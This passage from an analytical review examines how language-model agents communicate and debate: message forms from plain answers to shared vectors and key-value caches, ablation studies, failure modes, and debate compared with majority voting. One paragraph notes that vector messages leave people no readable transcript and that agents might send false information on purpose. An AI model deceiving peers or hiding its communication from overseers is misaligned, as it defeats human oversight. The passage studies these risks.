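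A message format can help most with disclosure. It can require each member to share a private fact, give turns to those who have said little, and delay the vote until they have spoken. It can also keep members from seeing each other's preferences too early. Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found in 2010 that seeing these preferences early makes group decisions worse. For GPT-4.1 on HiddenBench, failure to disclose facts was nearly the whole problem. But requiring members to disclose everything is practical only when each holds a few facts. When each holds hundreds, someone first has to ask for the right one, as in the lookup task described earlier.

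A format that counts private ballots instead of public statements can also reveal withheld answers, but formats have less influence on what members believe. The people choosing a city often had enough facts in front of them and still picked the early favourite. A private ballot would not have helped them, or an agent that has already adopted the majority's answer as its own.

All the members in these experiments wanted the right answer, and in the strictest formats software copied their facts word for word. Required disclosure is less reliable when members write their own reports and would gain from a wrong decision. In Brandts and Cooper's experiment, managers received false reports under these conditions.

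## What language models send each other: answers, reasoning, summaries and vectors

In the hidden-profile experiments, groups of agents did best when the rules required them to share their facts. When all the agents see the same question, they have no private facts to share, and the designer instead has to decide how much of each agent's reasoning to share with the others.

### One sum in five messages

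Suppose two agents have to work out 23 + 14 × 17 − 36. The answer is 225, but one agent miscalculates 14 × 17 as 228 instead of 238 and gets 215. The table shows five messages that this agent could send. The token counts are rough because models split text differently.

| Form | Message | Tokens | What the receiver can check | What the message leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 215 | 1 to 3 | Whether the answers match | All the working |
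| Answer with confidence | 215, 80 per cent sure | About 8 | Whether the answers match | All the working, and the basis for the 80 per cent |
| Full reasoning | Multiply first: 14 × 17 = 228. Then 23 + 228 = 251, and 251 − 36 = 215. | About 40 | Every step, including the wrong product | Other digits the sender nearly wrote |
| Summary | Multiplied first, then added and subtracted, giving 215. | About 15 | The order of the operations | The wrong product |
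| Vectors | A list of several thousand numbers in place of each token | About 40 positions | Possibly every step, and how close the sender came to writing 238 | Any text that a person could read |

If a receiver got 225 and is sent only a different answer, it can tell that one of the two agents is wrong, but not which. A confidence figure helps identify the wrong agent only if agents are less sure when they are wrong. With the full reasoning, the receiver can find the mistake by redoing one multiplication. This helps little here, since an agent that can check 14 × 17 could do the whole calculation itself. Reasoning is more useful when checking a solution is much easier than finding one.

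Sharing full reasoning uses many tokens because the sender has to write it and every other agent has to read it. If five agents each write a 300-token solution and read the other four, one round takes 1,500 tokens of writing and 6,000 of reading. Summaries reduce the reading, but a model has to write them. The summary in the table also leaves out the only line that contains the mistake.

### Full text by default

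Nearly all research on debate among language models has used full text. Motger and colleagues found 151 debate systems in their 141 studies. The agents exchanged natural language in all but one of these systems (99.3 per cent). Software passed messages on unchanged in 86.1 per cent of systems, and agents received summaries in 10.6 per cent. The review's last literature search was in July 2025, so these figures miss most of the newer vector methods.

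Claims that debate works are therefore usually about agents that pass on full texts unchanged. Each text gives the agent reading it an answer, an argument for that answer and a few hundred extra words about the problem. Any of these could improve the agent's accuracy, so an improvement doesn't show that the agents persuaded each other by argument. Failed debates are also hard to interpret, because a message with less in it might have worked.

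The few comparisons of long messages with summaries are fairly encouraging for summaries. According to Motger and colleagues, they can greatly reduce the text that agents exchange while keeping accuracy competitive. Some systems use both. In one, agents can read complete answers from their own group but only the viewpoints of agents outside it.

Researchers have studied structured fields even less. The survey classifies the way agents express messages as either natural language or vectors, so it can't show whether a form with labelled fields works better than prose. Chu and Shen's comparison of machine manual layouts is one of the cleaner ones because only the layout changed. The compact version helped because it fitted within the message limit. Comparing a form with prose is harder because adding fields usually changes the content too.

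### Taking parts out of the message

Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, examined which parts of a full-text message matter. They ran five systems, each with three agents and three rounds, on 4,133 questions in mathematics, general question answering and code. Two were chains in which agents responded in turn, one was a debate with a judge, and in the other two all the agents revised their answers together. The agents were copies of a single Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, either the general version or the one trained for code.

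The language model GPT-4o labelled each sentence in the agents' messages as one of the following:

- an answer;
- reasoning;
- verification of earlier steps;
- a reference to another agent's message;
- a statement that the answer was unchanged.

Chun and Ahmed then reran the systems with one category masked, so that the other agents never saw it. As a control, they masked random stretches of text of the same average length. With the code model, the random masking never changed accuracy by more than 1.2 percentage points.

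Hiding the answers improved average accuracy for both models in all three subjects, by 0.3 to 8.4 points. The largest gains were in mathematics, in a simple chain of agents with no assigned roles. With the code model, that chain's accuracy rose from 33 to 50 per cent. This may be because agents who can't see an answer have to work one out instead of copying it. But with the same model, the systems in which all the agents revised together already got 77 per cent right in mathematics, and hiding answers added only 1 or 2 points, so it may mostly help systems that otherwise perform badly.

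The averages provide little support for the claim in the paper's abstract that performance drops significantly without reasoning and verification. Hiding reasoning changed average accuracy by less than 2 points in question answering, in code and, with the general model, in mathematics. In that last case, large effects cancelled out, as accuracy rose by 18 points in the chain without roles and fell by 19 in a chain whose agents had roles. Hiding verification raised average accuracy in question answering by nearly 5 points with both models.

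Some of the largest figures can't be right. In one chain working on code, hiding statements that an answer was unchanged reportedly added 70 points to an accuracy of 35 per cent, which would make 105 per cent. In another system, hiding references to other agents reportedly lowered accuracy in question answering by 31 points. Fewer than one message in a thousand contained such a reference, and each question involved at most nine messages, so hiding the references could have affected less than 1 per cent of the questions. I trust the finding about answers more than the rest, because answers appear in most messages and the average effect has the same sign throughout.

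Chun and Ahmed also tested a remedy. Agents' messages had to include reasoning, verification and references to earlier messages, and software returned incomplete ones up to three times. Chun and Ahmed report that this recovered up to 86 per cent of failed cases. However, the highest rates were for questions that the ordinary system answered correctly and got wrong only when part of the messages was hidden. For questions it got wrong either way, average recovery ranged from 4 to 30 per cent, depending on the model and subject. Running the system again without the remedy would also have fixed some of these. They tested the remedy only on failures, so it is unknown how many correct answers it would have made wrong.

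### What failed debates have in common

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines debates that ended with a wrong answer. Open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters debated 7,300 tasks from eight datasets, covering finance, medicine, ethics, programming, general knowledge and questions that require several facts. Of the debates that ended with a wrong answer, 3,211 had lasted more than one round. Language models labelled the problems in each of these, and their labels agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of 200.

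In 94.9 per cent of the failed debates, the agents failed to recover from an error or use a correction, and in 83.4 per cent they had a problem with how they reached agreement. The first figure is high almost by definition, since agents that end with a wrong answer have not corrected their mistakes. A comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. The table shows the percentage of debates with each problem, adjusted for differences in the mix of tasks.

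| Problem | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misused tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreement too early | 20% | 71% |
| Wrong framing that persisted | 8% | 60% |

Bad reasoning was as common in debates that succeeded as in those that failed, which suggests that how agents respond to each other's mistakes matters more than whether they make any. Even if an agent writes out every step, as in the sum above, the message does no good if the receiver adopts 215 without checking. Some of the difference in the last row was inevitable, though, because persistent wrong framing is nearly the same thing as being wrong at the end.

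In 13.5 per cent of debates, the group suppressed a correct answer that a minority held at the start. Such a minority changed the outcome in only 5.8 per cent of debates. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent on two datasets of questions that require several facts.

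The results are weak evidence about the best length for a message. Correct answers came with shorter explanations in medicine, ethics and one of the datasets whose questions require several facts, but agents may write more when a question is hard. A fair test would set different length limits for the same questions.

### Sending the words an agent nearly chose

CIPHER was the only system in Motger and colleagues' survey that did not use natural language. Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023) designed it, in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, to keep information that is lost in text. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, but it normally puts only one token into the message. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, one token can carry at most about 15 bits.

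1. The model reads the question and calculates a probability for every possible next token.
2. Instead of picking a token, the software takes the embedding of each one, which is the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. It averages these lists, giving each a weight equal to the token's probability.
3. The average goes back into the model as if it were the next word, and the process repeats until the average is closest to the embedding of the token that marks the end of a text.
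4. The software inserts the whole sequence of averages into the other agent's prompt, and that agent replies in the same way.
5. After the last round, the software replaces each average with the token whose embedding is nearest, which produces a readable answer.

In symbols, the vector at each position is **e** = Σ *pᵢ***e***ᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the probability of token *i* and **e***ᵢ* is its embedding. Suppose the agent in the example assigns a probability of 55 per cent to 2 and 45 per cent to 3 when it writes the middle digit of 228. A text message contains only the 2. The vector is 0.55 times the embedding of "2" plus 0.45 times that of "3", so the receiver gets a hint that the product might be 238.

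Pham and colleagues tested whether CIPHER's advantage came from these uncertain positions. Using averages only at those positions worked about as well as using them everywhere, but using them only where the model's predictions were confident sharply reduced accuracy.

The next table shows the percentage of correct answers with LLaMA2-70B, a model from Meta. Debates had two agents and three rounds.

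| Test | One answer | Majority of five answers | Text debate | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 60.0 | 64.3 | 64.8 | 66.0 |
| High-school mathematics | 38.3 | 41.3 | 39.4 | 41.5 |
| Psychology | 73.6 | 74.0 | 74.2 | 75.0 |
| Formal logic | 46.0 | 44.4 | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| Arithmetic | 79.5 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 85.0 |

Pham and colleagues report gains of 0.5 to 5.0 points over text debate across all their models and tests. Some of these gains are small. The test set of school word problems had 200 questions, so a lead of 1.2 points amounts to two or three questions. In high-school mathematics, a majority vote among five independent answers, the same number of responses as in a debate, came within 0.2 points of CIPHER. The debates took more computation than the vote because the agents had to read each other's messages. CIPHER's advantage was clearer in logic and arithmetic.

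In another test, LLaMA2-70B debated arithmetic problems with the weaker LLaMA-65B. The weaker model's accuracy rose from 32.5 to 60.5 per cent in a text debate and from 35.0 to 62.5 per cent with CIPHER. Both formats improved it by about 28 points, so nearly all of the benefit came from debating a stronger partner rather than from receiving vectors instead of words.

### Passing on a model's internal state

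CIPHER works at the level of words and needs two models that share a vocabulary. Its successors send hidden states, which are lists of numbers from deeper inside the model. Each layer produces a new hidden state for every token the model processes. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a 2025 method, AC, which inserts the hidden state of the sender's last token into the receiver. Interlat, published in 2026, sends a whole sequence of hidden states.

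Other methods send the key-value cache. When a model reads a text, every layer stores two lists of numbers for each token in this cache, called a key and a value, so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new word. In *Agent Primitives* (2026), software joins the sender's cache to the receiver's at every layer and renumbers the positions to make one continuous sequence. The receiver then continues as if it had read the sender's text.

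Joining caches directly works only between copies of the same model. The LatentMAS system shares caches this way, including steps of "latent thought" that the sender never turned into words. C2C (cache-to-cache) trains an additional network to translate one model's cache for a different model.

These messages are very large. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the cache holds about 74,000 numbers for each token. At the usual two bytes per number, the 40-token solution to the sum would take up about 6 megabytes. But a message can contain far more information than the receiver can use, a distinction *LatentLens* (2026) also emphasises.

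### Swapping in the wrong message

If an agent's accuracy rises when it receives a cache, the agent may have used the cache's content, or the extra numbers may have changed its behaviour in some general way. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, separated these possibilities by giving the agent a cache from a different question. The wrong cache is as well formed as the right one, so any difference in accuracy between the two must come from their content.

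They first ran LatentMAS on a task that the receiver couldn't solve alone. The sender saw four invented pairs of words, and the receiver had to say which word was paired with a given one. They then used standard tests in mathematics, science and medicine, where the receiver saw the whole question. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy.

| Task | Right cache | Cache from another question |
|---|---|---|
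| Word pairs known only to the sender | 100% | 11% |
| School word problems | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Science questions | 96.6% | 97.0% |
| Medical questions | 75.2% | 74.8% |

In the word-pair task, the receiver clearly used the message. When given the cache from a different question, it scored below chance because it often chose the answer that fitted that question's word pairs. On the standard tests, switching the cache made no detectable difference to this model's scores. Across three sizes of Qwen3, the right cache improved scores by less than 2.8 points, if at all. The average gain over text reported for LatentMAS is 2.8 points.

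On the medical questions, a cache from another patient's case worked almost as well as the right one. Comparing the right cache only with a blank one could have been misleading, because replacing every number with zero lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, which might look like proof that the message mattered. Lorè and colleagues used dummy text to avoid this problem when they tested messages in games.

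Private facts don't help the receiver if the method can't deliver them. With C2C, the receiver got about 23 per cent of the word pairs right whether it was given the correct cache or a wrong one. *Draft-KV* (2026) reports a similar result for C2C on ordinary science questions, using two much smaller models. Receiving a cache raised accuracy by 13.4 and 15.4 points on two tests, but the correct cache raised it by only 0 and 0.4 points more than a mismatched one.

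### Equal computing budgets

A sender also adds computation, and the receiver might have done as well if it had been given that computation instead. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) tested this with LatentMAS by comparing the sender's message with one the receiver produced for itself using the same amount of computation.

With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the sender's message raised accuracy on competition mathematics by 15 percentage points over no message, while a message about a different problem raised it by 8.3 points. Accuracy was 6.7 points higher with the sender's message than with one the receiver produced itself, but the confidence interval included zero. On school word problems, the self-produced message did 2 points better, a difference that could also be due to chance. The best evidence for having a separate sender came from the 8-billion-parameter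 model, which scored 10 points higher on competition mathematics with the sender's message than with its own. That result comes from one run on 40 problems, and the confidence interval runs from 2.5 to 20 points.

So it is doubtful that the gains in accuracy would remain under an equal budget when all agents see the same question. The case that sharing caches saves computation is stronger. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) measured the computation per question when a 4-billion-parameter model helped one twice its size. Text exchange took 37.7 trillion operations, the receiver working alone took 19.9 trillion, and the paper's method of sharing caches took 12.6 trillion. In the text exchange, the sender wrote about 1,000 tokens per question, whereas the sender of a cache only had to read.

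In the same paper, a larger model sent information to a smaller one, which answered questions that require facts from several documents. The smaller model got 56 per cent exactly right with shared caches, 24 per cent with text and 36 per cent when it read all the documents itself. But the text messages also contained the complete documents, labelled by sender. If labelling the documents lowered the model's score by 12 points, the text format was probably poor, and a better layout might have removed much of the advantage of shared caches.

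Longer vector messages are not reliably better than short ones. Zhang and Emu cite compression experiments in which a shortened cache matched or beat the full one on several tests. *LatCom* (2026) compresses messages from several senders together into a fixed number of vectors. Across seven tests, it was slightly more accurate on average than LatentMAS and used far fewer resources.

### Messages that people can't read

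If agents exchange vectors, people can't follow the discussion. Anyone reading the text version of the sum could spot the mistake in 228, but they couldn't find it by looking at 6 megabytes of cache. Cheng and colleagues list the missing transcript among the drawbacks of sharing caches, along with the need for compatible models. The problem is more serious if an agent might send false information on purpose, a risk that *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) examines in groups that share caches.

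Pham and colleagues reply that people don't necessarily need to understand the intermediate stages of a debate. That may be acceptable for a sum whose answer is easy to check, but not when the discussion is the only evidence of how a group reached its decision. They also say that people can read CIPHER's messages by replacing each vector with the nearest token. In the example, this would probably turn the mixture of 2 and 3 back into a plain 2. The translation removes the information that gave the vectors an advantage over text, so a person would not see what influenced the receiver. This method also doesn't work for key-value caches, which don't consist of averaged word embeddings.

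As a compromise, agents in *HyLaT* (2026) exchange both text and vectors, with six vectors per turn. People can read the text, but it may not reveal what the vectors contribute. Researchers could test whether the vectors affected the decision by replacing them with vectors from another question and keeping the text the same, though this would not show what the vectors meant.

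## Rounds, order and visibility in debates among language models

Most debates among language models use ordinary text, but the designer still has to decide how many times the agents revise their answers, who speaks first and whose messages each agent reads. These choices affect how often the group is right, how much its members agree and how many tokens it uses. A choice that improves one of these can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

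### The basic algorithm

Yilun Du and colleagues published the best-known version of multi-agent debate in 2023, and most later studies use it with small changes.

1. Each agent answers the question alone and explains its reasoning.
2. Software shows each agent the other agents' latest responses together with its own.
3. Each agent writes an updated answer.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, usually two or three.
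5. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer.

Du's team reported higher accuracy on arithmetic and reasoning tests, which prompted much further work. Those scores are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old. They were also hard to interpret because the final vote can raise accuracy by itself.

### Why another round may not help

Choi and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect little from the exchange. In their model, an agent's belief consists of counts, one for each possible answer, and the agent gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total. Suppose an agent has two counts for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, so it answers correctly with probability 2/3. When it hears a peer's answer, it adds one to the count for that answer. A right answer raises its belief in the truth to 3/4, and a wrong one lowers it to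 2/4. If the peer is also right with probability 2/3, the agent's expected belief after hearing it is

(2/3)(3/4) + (1/3)(2/4) = 2/3

The message raises the agent's confidence in the right answer in some cases and lowers it in others, but on average leaves it unchanged. This holds for any counts. If the right answer has *a* of the *n* counts, the agent's belief in it is *p* = *a*/*n*. After one message from a peer with the same belief, the agent's expected belief is (*a* + *p*) ÷ (*n* + 1), which again equals *p*. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value equals its present value.

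The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the peers whose answers it sees. A better-informed peer can raise an agent's expected belief in the right answer, but the peer's own expected belief then falls. Suppose one agent has counts of two to one for the right answer, the other has one to two, and each sees one answer from the other. Their expected beliefs in the right answer move from 2/3 and 1/3 to 7/12 and 5/12, and the average stays at 1/2.

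A group's vote can get worse even if each agent's expected belief stays the same. If five agents each start with a belief of 2/3 in the right answer and answer independently, the majority is right about 79 per cent of the time. If each then adds all five answers to its counts and answers again, each is still right two-thirds of the time, but the majority is right only about 76 per cent of the time. The agents now share the same evidence, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and voting corrects fewer of them.

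Voting favours the most common answer. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* that a majority vote can fail even when individual agents have the right answer. If a model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one, adding more copies of it makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

### Messages that count for more than a vote

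The result assumes that a message counts as one more vote, whatever it says, but an argument can count for more. Suppose a right answer comes with working that the listener can check, and so adds two counts instead of one. The listener's expected belief in the right answer is then (2/3)(4/5) + (1/3)(2/4), or 70 per cent. If wrong answers instead come with the more persuasive arguments and add two counts, it is (2/3)(3/4) + (1/3)(2/5), or about 63 per cent. Arguments therefore help only if they are more persuasive for right answers than for wrong ones, much as reconsidering helped in the withholding model only if it did better than a coin toss.

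The assumption also fails when an agent has new evidence. In the model, a copy that has read the same question only adds another sample of the same belief. In a hidden profile task, an agent may hold a fact that the others lack and that should change what everyone believes, so the listener would be wrong to count it as a single vote.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues say in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that plain debate lacks varied starting views and well-calibrated statements of confidence. Either could make messages differ in useful ways, though stated confidence helps only if agents are less confident when they are wrong.

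### Debate against a vote on the first answers

Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on seven tests of mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and judging which response people prefer. Each group had five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. In full debates, every agent saw every answer, and in sparse debates, agents saw only some of the others' answers. In centralised debates, one agent combined the others' responses into an updated answer. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

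| | Qwen, 2 rounds | Qwen, 5 rounds | Llama, 2 rounds | Llama, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full debate | 73.8 | 70.5 | 69.3 | 67.6 |
| Sparse debate | 73.3 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 67.5 |
| Centralised debate | 65.5 | 66.7 | 60.9 | 56.7 |

A single agent averaged 72.1 per cent with Qwen and 62.0 per cent with Llama. A vote on the five initial answers scored 76.9 and 72.4 per cent, better than every form of debate in the table. With Llama, a full two-round debate gained 7 points over a single agent, but voting alone gained 10.

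Qwen's vote beat a full two-round debate on average only because of the two mathematics tests. On the other five tests, the debate did about 1 point better. In arithmetic, the vote was right 99 per cent of the time, a single agent 81 per cent and a three-round debate 67 per cent. The researchers report that agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat across rounds, as the theorem predicts. But the arithmetic debate ended well below a single agent, so it seems to have done worse than the neutral exchange in the theorem's model.

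The researchers also tried to steer debates towards correct answers. When software froze every correct answer as soon as it appeared, full debates over five rounds reached 83 per cent accuracy with Qwen. This requires the answer key, so they tested two substitutes that pulled agents towards the previous round's majority. These scored between 75 and 76 per cent, better than ordinary debate but slightly worse than the original vote.

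In a similar comparison, *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) mixed strong and weak models. Groups of three debated for two rounds, and the researchers took a vote before and after. They used 100 questions from each of three tests and ran everything five times. The table shows five of their ten groups.

| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
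| Three GPT-4o mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two GPT-4o mini, one Mistral-7B | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| One Llama-3.1-8B, two Mistral-7B | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |

Debate lowered accuracy on common-sense questions in all ten groups and on general knowledge questions in seven, by an average of 3.4 points on each. In school mathematics, accuracy rose in six groups and fell in four, for an average gain of 0.3 points. Many of the changes are small compared with their standard errors of 1 to 4 points, but it would be surprising for common-sense accuracy to fall in all ten groups by chance alone, even though the groups share models and questions.

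Wynn and colleagues also found that agents changed from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. An agent was most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent agreed with it. Telling agents they would receive a payoff for each correct answer did not fix this, and in many cases they gave up right answers more often.

### Equal budgets

Neither comparison gave voting and debate the same amount of computation. With five agents, a vote takes five model calls, and a two-round debate takes 15. In a full network with 300-token responses, the debating agents also read a total of 12,000 tokens of each other's text. Voting won despite using less computation, so the results still support it, but they understate how well it could do with as much computation as debate.

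A fairer comparison for a two-round debate among five agents would be a vote among 15 independent answers. In the example where each answer is right two-thirds of the time, increasing the number of answers from five to 15 would raise the vote's accuracy from 79 to 91 per cent. Real copies of a model make many of the same mistakes, so they would gain less.

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) cites work by Wunderlich and colleagues that held budgets equal. Debate or another way of combining models did better at some budgets, and repeated answers from one model did better at others. Anyone who claims that debate beats voting therefore needs to state the budget as well as the task.

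### Puzzles that agents can check

Debate did much better in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), which used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who can do either. Three agents had to work out each character's role from what the characters said. Each agent first proposed a full solution alone. The agents then went through the characters one at a time, arguing in turn about each and privately revising their answers. At the end, a majority vote settled each role, and GPT-5 broke ties.

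The share of agents with a completely correct solution rose from 35 to 77 per cent with four characters, and from 23 to 45 per cent with eight. The accuracy of the groups' combined answers rose even more with four characters, from 17 to 69 per cent. This larger gain overstates the benefit of debate, because the groups' first combined answers were much worse than those of their average member, possibly because three agents who name three different roles leave no majority.

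These puzzles suit debate because a proposed solution is easier to check than to find. An agent that has missed the answer can test a peer's suggestion against each character's statement, so right answers should be more persuasive than wrong ones. The debate also led the agents through the puzzle one character at a time and gave them far more computation than they had for their initial proposals. No condition had a lone agent review each character in the same way, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from other agents' arguments.

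Wu and colleagues then changed parts of the format and estimated the effects from 745 games, using the share of roles that the group got right.

| Change | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Agents see each other's confidence scores | +2.3 points | 1.7 |
| Different rule for the order in which characters come up | 3.5 points | 1.9 |
| Second pass through all the characters | +1.9 points | 1.5 |

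None of these effects was statistically significant, although the data can't rule out a gain of about 5 points from a second pass, which roughly doubles the amount of discussion. Order here means which character the agents discuss first, so these results don't show which agent should speak first.

Adding a fourth agent raised accuracy by a significant 6.6 points, but that agent was always the strongest model in the line-up, so the gain may come from its ability rather than the group's size. Ability also affected how often agents escaped a wrong majority. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34 per cent of cases, compared with only 4 per cent for a weaker version of the same model.

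### How often agents change their minds

Qian measured how often agents change their answers during debates on 50 opinion questions with no correct answer. In the two-agent debates, the agents were two copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, two different GPT-5.6 models, or two models from different developers. After each reply, agents privately recorded their current choice and how much they agreed with the message they had just answered.

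Agents switched options in 4.1 per cent of turns when the models were identical, 5.2 per cent when they were related and 4.8 per cent when they were unrelated. More than nine in ten agents ended the debate with their original choice, including in debates with three members, partly because there was little disagreement to resolve. Without instructions about tone, agents reported strong agreement with 65 to 92 per cent of the messages they answered.

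Qian then tried to create disagreement. Instructing agents to stress-test every position cut reports of strong agreement to between 10 and 19 per cent of replies. In a further experiment with unrelated models, Qian privately instructed one agent to oppose the other's main conclusion. The other agent reported leaning towards disagreement in 76 per cent of replies, up from 26 per cent, but it switched options in only 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 6.4 per cent in ordinary debates.

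Some arguments did change agents' answers. When an agent reported strong agreement with a peer's objection, it always switched in the GPT-5.6 pairs and switched 55 per cent of the time in the mixed pairs, though each figure comes from no more than 20 turns. In one such case, the peer had pointed out how people would ordinarily read the survey question, which the first agent had not considered. Qian concludes that designers should give agents different information or tools rather than rely on different models to produce disagreement.

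Having to answer first may also make agents harder to persuade. With only the question in the prompt, Qwen3.8-27B gave the option it had chosen a probability of 46 per cent. Adding its own answer to the prompt raised this to 93 per cent, and later arguments barely changed it. Qian measured these probabilities with the model's reasoning switched off, so part of the rise may come from reasoning the model had done earlier.

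The older and smaller models in the study by Wynn and colleagues readily gave up right answers, while these newer ones held on to their opinions. The questions also differed, so the contrast doesn't prove that newer models are generally more stubborn. Neither tendency is good in itself, since a debate needs agents that change wrong answers and keep right ones.

### When to stop

Designers often stop a debate as soon as the agents agree. Wang, Xie and colleagues warn in *From Debate to Decision* that this can commit a system confidently to a wrong answer. The counting model shows how agreement can become more common but less reliable during a debate. If five agents choose between two answers and each starts with a belief of 2/3 in the right one, their first answers are unanimous about 14 per cent of the time, and 97 per cent of those unanimous answers are right. After one exchange, they are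 unanimous about 20 per cent of the time, but only 93 per cent of the unanimous answers are right.

Extra rounds don't solve this problem. In the comparison by Choi and colleagues, full debates lost 2 to 3 points between the second and fifth rounds, and the longer debates with Qwen scored below a single agent. They also cite an earlier study of decision rules in which more rounds lowered performance. A designer can keep the agents' first answers, which the debate produces anyway, and treat unanimity among them as stronger evidence than unanimity after discussion.

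### Speaking at once or in turn

In the basic algorithm, all agents answer at the same time, without seeing each other's answers from the current round. When they speak in turn, early speakers have more influence. If five agents are each right two-thirds of the time and everyone copies the first speaker, the group is right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for a majority vote on independent answers.

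*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) compared the two formats on 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were to blame for a conflict. Groups drawn from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated until they assigned blame. When the models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 revised its verdict in 0.6 to 3.1 per cent of cases, compared with 28 to 41 per cent for the other two.

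When the agents spoke in turn, GPT-4.1 and Gemini conformed much more than Claude, and the speaking order strongly affected their verdicts, even though the previous result alone suggests that GPT-4.1 is the model least affected by others. This is probably because an agent speaking later reads other verdicts before committing to its own, so it can follow them without revising anything. A low revision rate in one format therefore doesn't show that an agent is independent in another.

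The experiment shows that results from testing one model's tendency to conform may not apply to a system with a different speaking order. It can't show which order leads to better judgements, because the dilemmas have no answer key.

### This round's messages or the last round's

*The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) isolated the effect of visibility more carefully. Over two rounds, three small open models estimated how each of 20 news events would affect inflation. The experiment was repeated five times. In one format, agents saw only what others had already said in the current round. In another, they saw everything from the previous round and nothing from the current one. A third added a judge, which ranked the agents after the first round, made the better ones more likely to speak early and silenced the worst. In the baseline, agents answered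 twice without seeing each other's answers.

| What agents saw | Replies that took a stance on a peer | Variety of words (0 to 1) | Agreement score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from others | – | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Current round | 32% | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Previous round | 28% | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Previous round, with ranking and silencing | 26% | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Whether agents saw the current round or the previous one made no significant difference on any of these measures. Both formats made the agents' wording more alike than in the baseline, but neither significantly increased agreement. The baseline agents wrote as many answers as those in the first two debate formats, and the same judge chose the better of two drafts each time. These comparisons therefore nearly match budgets, apart from the extra text that debating agents had to read.

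The agreement score is the proportion by which the variance of the forecasts fell between rounds, with any increase counted as zero, so random variation alone produces a positive score. If three agents drew unrelated forecasts from the same normal distribution in both rounds, the average score would be 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31, which is almost exactly what the agents without messages got. Agents who saw the previous round scored 0.36, barely above this level.

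Ranking and silencing clearly increased the score, but some of the increase may have come from counting fewer forecasts. If the score excludes the silenced agent's forecast, removing one of three agents at random would raise the expected score from 0.31 to about 0.42. Removing the agent the judge liked least could raise it further without persuading anybody. Zargari Marandi didn't measure whether the forecasts were accurate, so the format that produced the most agreement may have produced worse forecasts.

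### Fewer connections

Agents have less to read in a sparse network, where each sees messages from only some of the others. Limiting each of five agents to two neighbours would halve the text they read in each round. In tests by Choi and colleagues, sparse debates were about as accurate as full ones, and more accurate when Qwen did arithmetic, scoring 84 per cent against 76 per cent after two rounds. This may be because agents copy mistakes more slowly in a sparse network, which leaves more independent answers for the final vote.

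Passing everything through a central agent was the worst arrangement. With both models, it scored below a single agent, and Qwen got 43 per cent of the arithmetic questions right after two rounds. Among people, a central member could pull the group's estimate towards the truth or away from it. In these debates the central agent also wrote the updated answer, so a mistake in combining the responses could affect every member, however good their own answers had been.

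Sparse debate is therefore a reasonable way to reduce the computation needed if someone has already decided to hold a debate. It doesn't change the comparison with voting, which was more accurate on average and didn't require the agents to read each other's messages.

### Letting the listener interrupt

A designer can also save tokens by ending messages early. In *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026), the speaker's message arrives in pieces of 16 tokens, and after each piece the listener can stop the speaker and reply. The researchers tested this in a word-guessing game, meeting scheduling, and a debate where a moderator listens to two sides and picks the correct answer. The table gives the success rate and the number of tokens written when the listener was Llama-3.1-8B.

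| Format | Word game | Meetings | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full messages | 74%, 346 | 27%, 1,361 | 52%, 1,531 |
| Speakers told to be concise | 75%, 277 | 26%, 1,155 | 52%, 829 |
| Listener told it may interrupt | 50%, 461 | 20%, 1,778 | 54%, 1,690 |
| Listener trained to interrupt | 74%, 262 | 31%, 1,042 | 58%, 782 |

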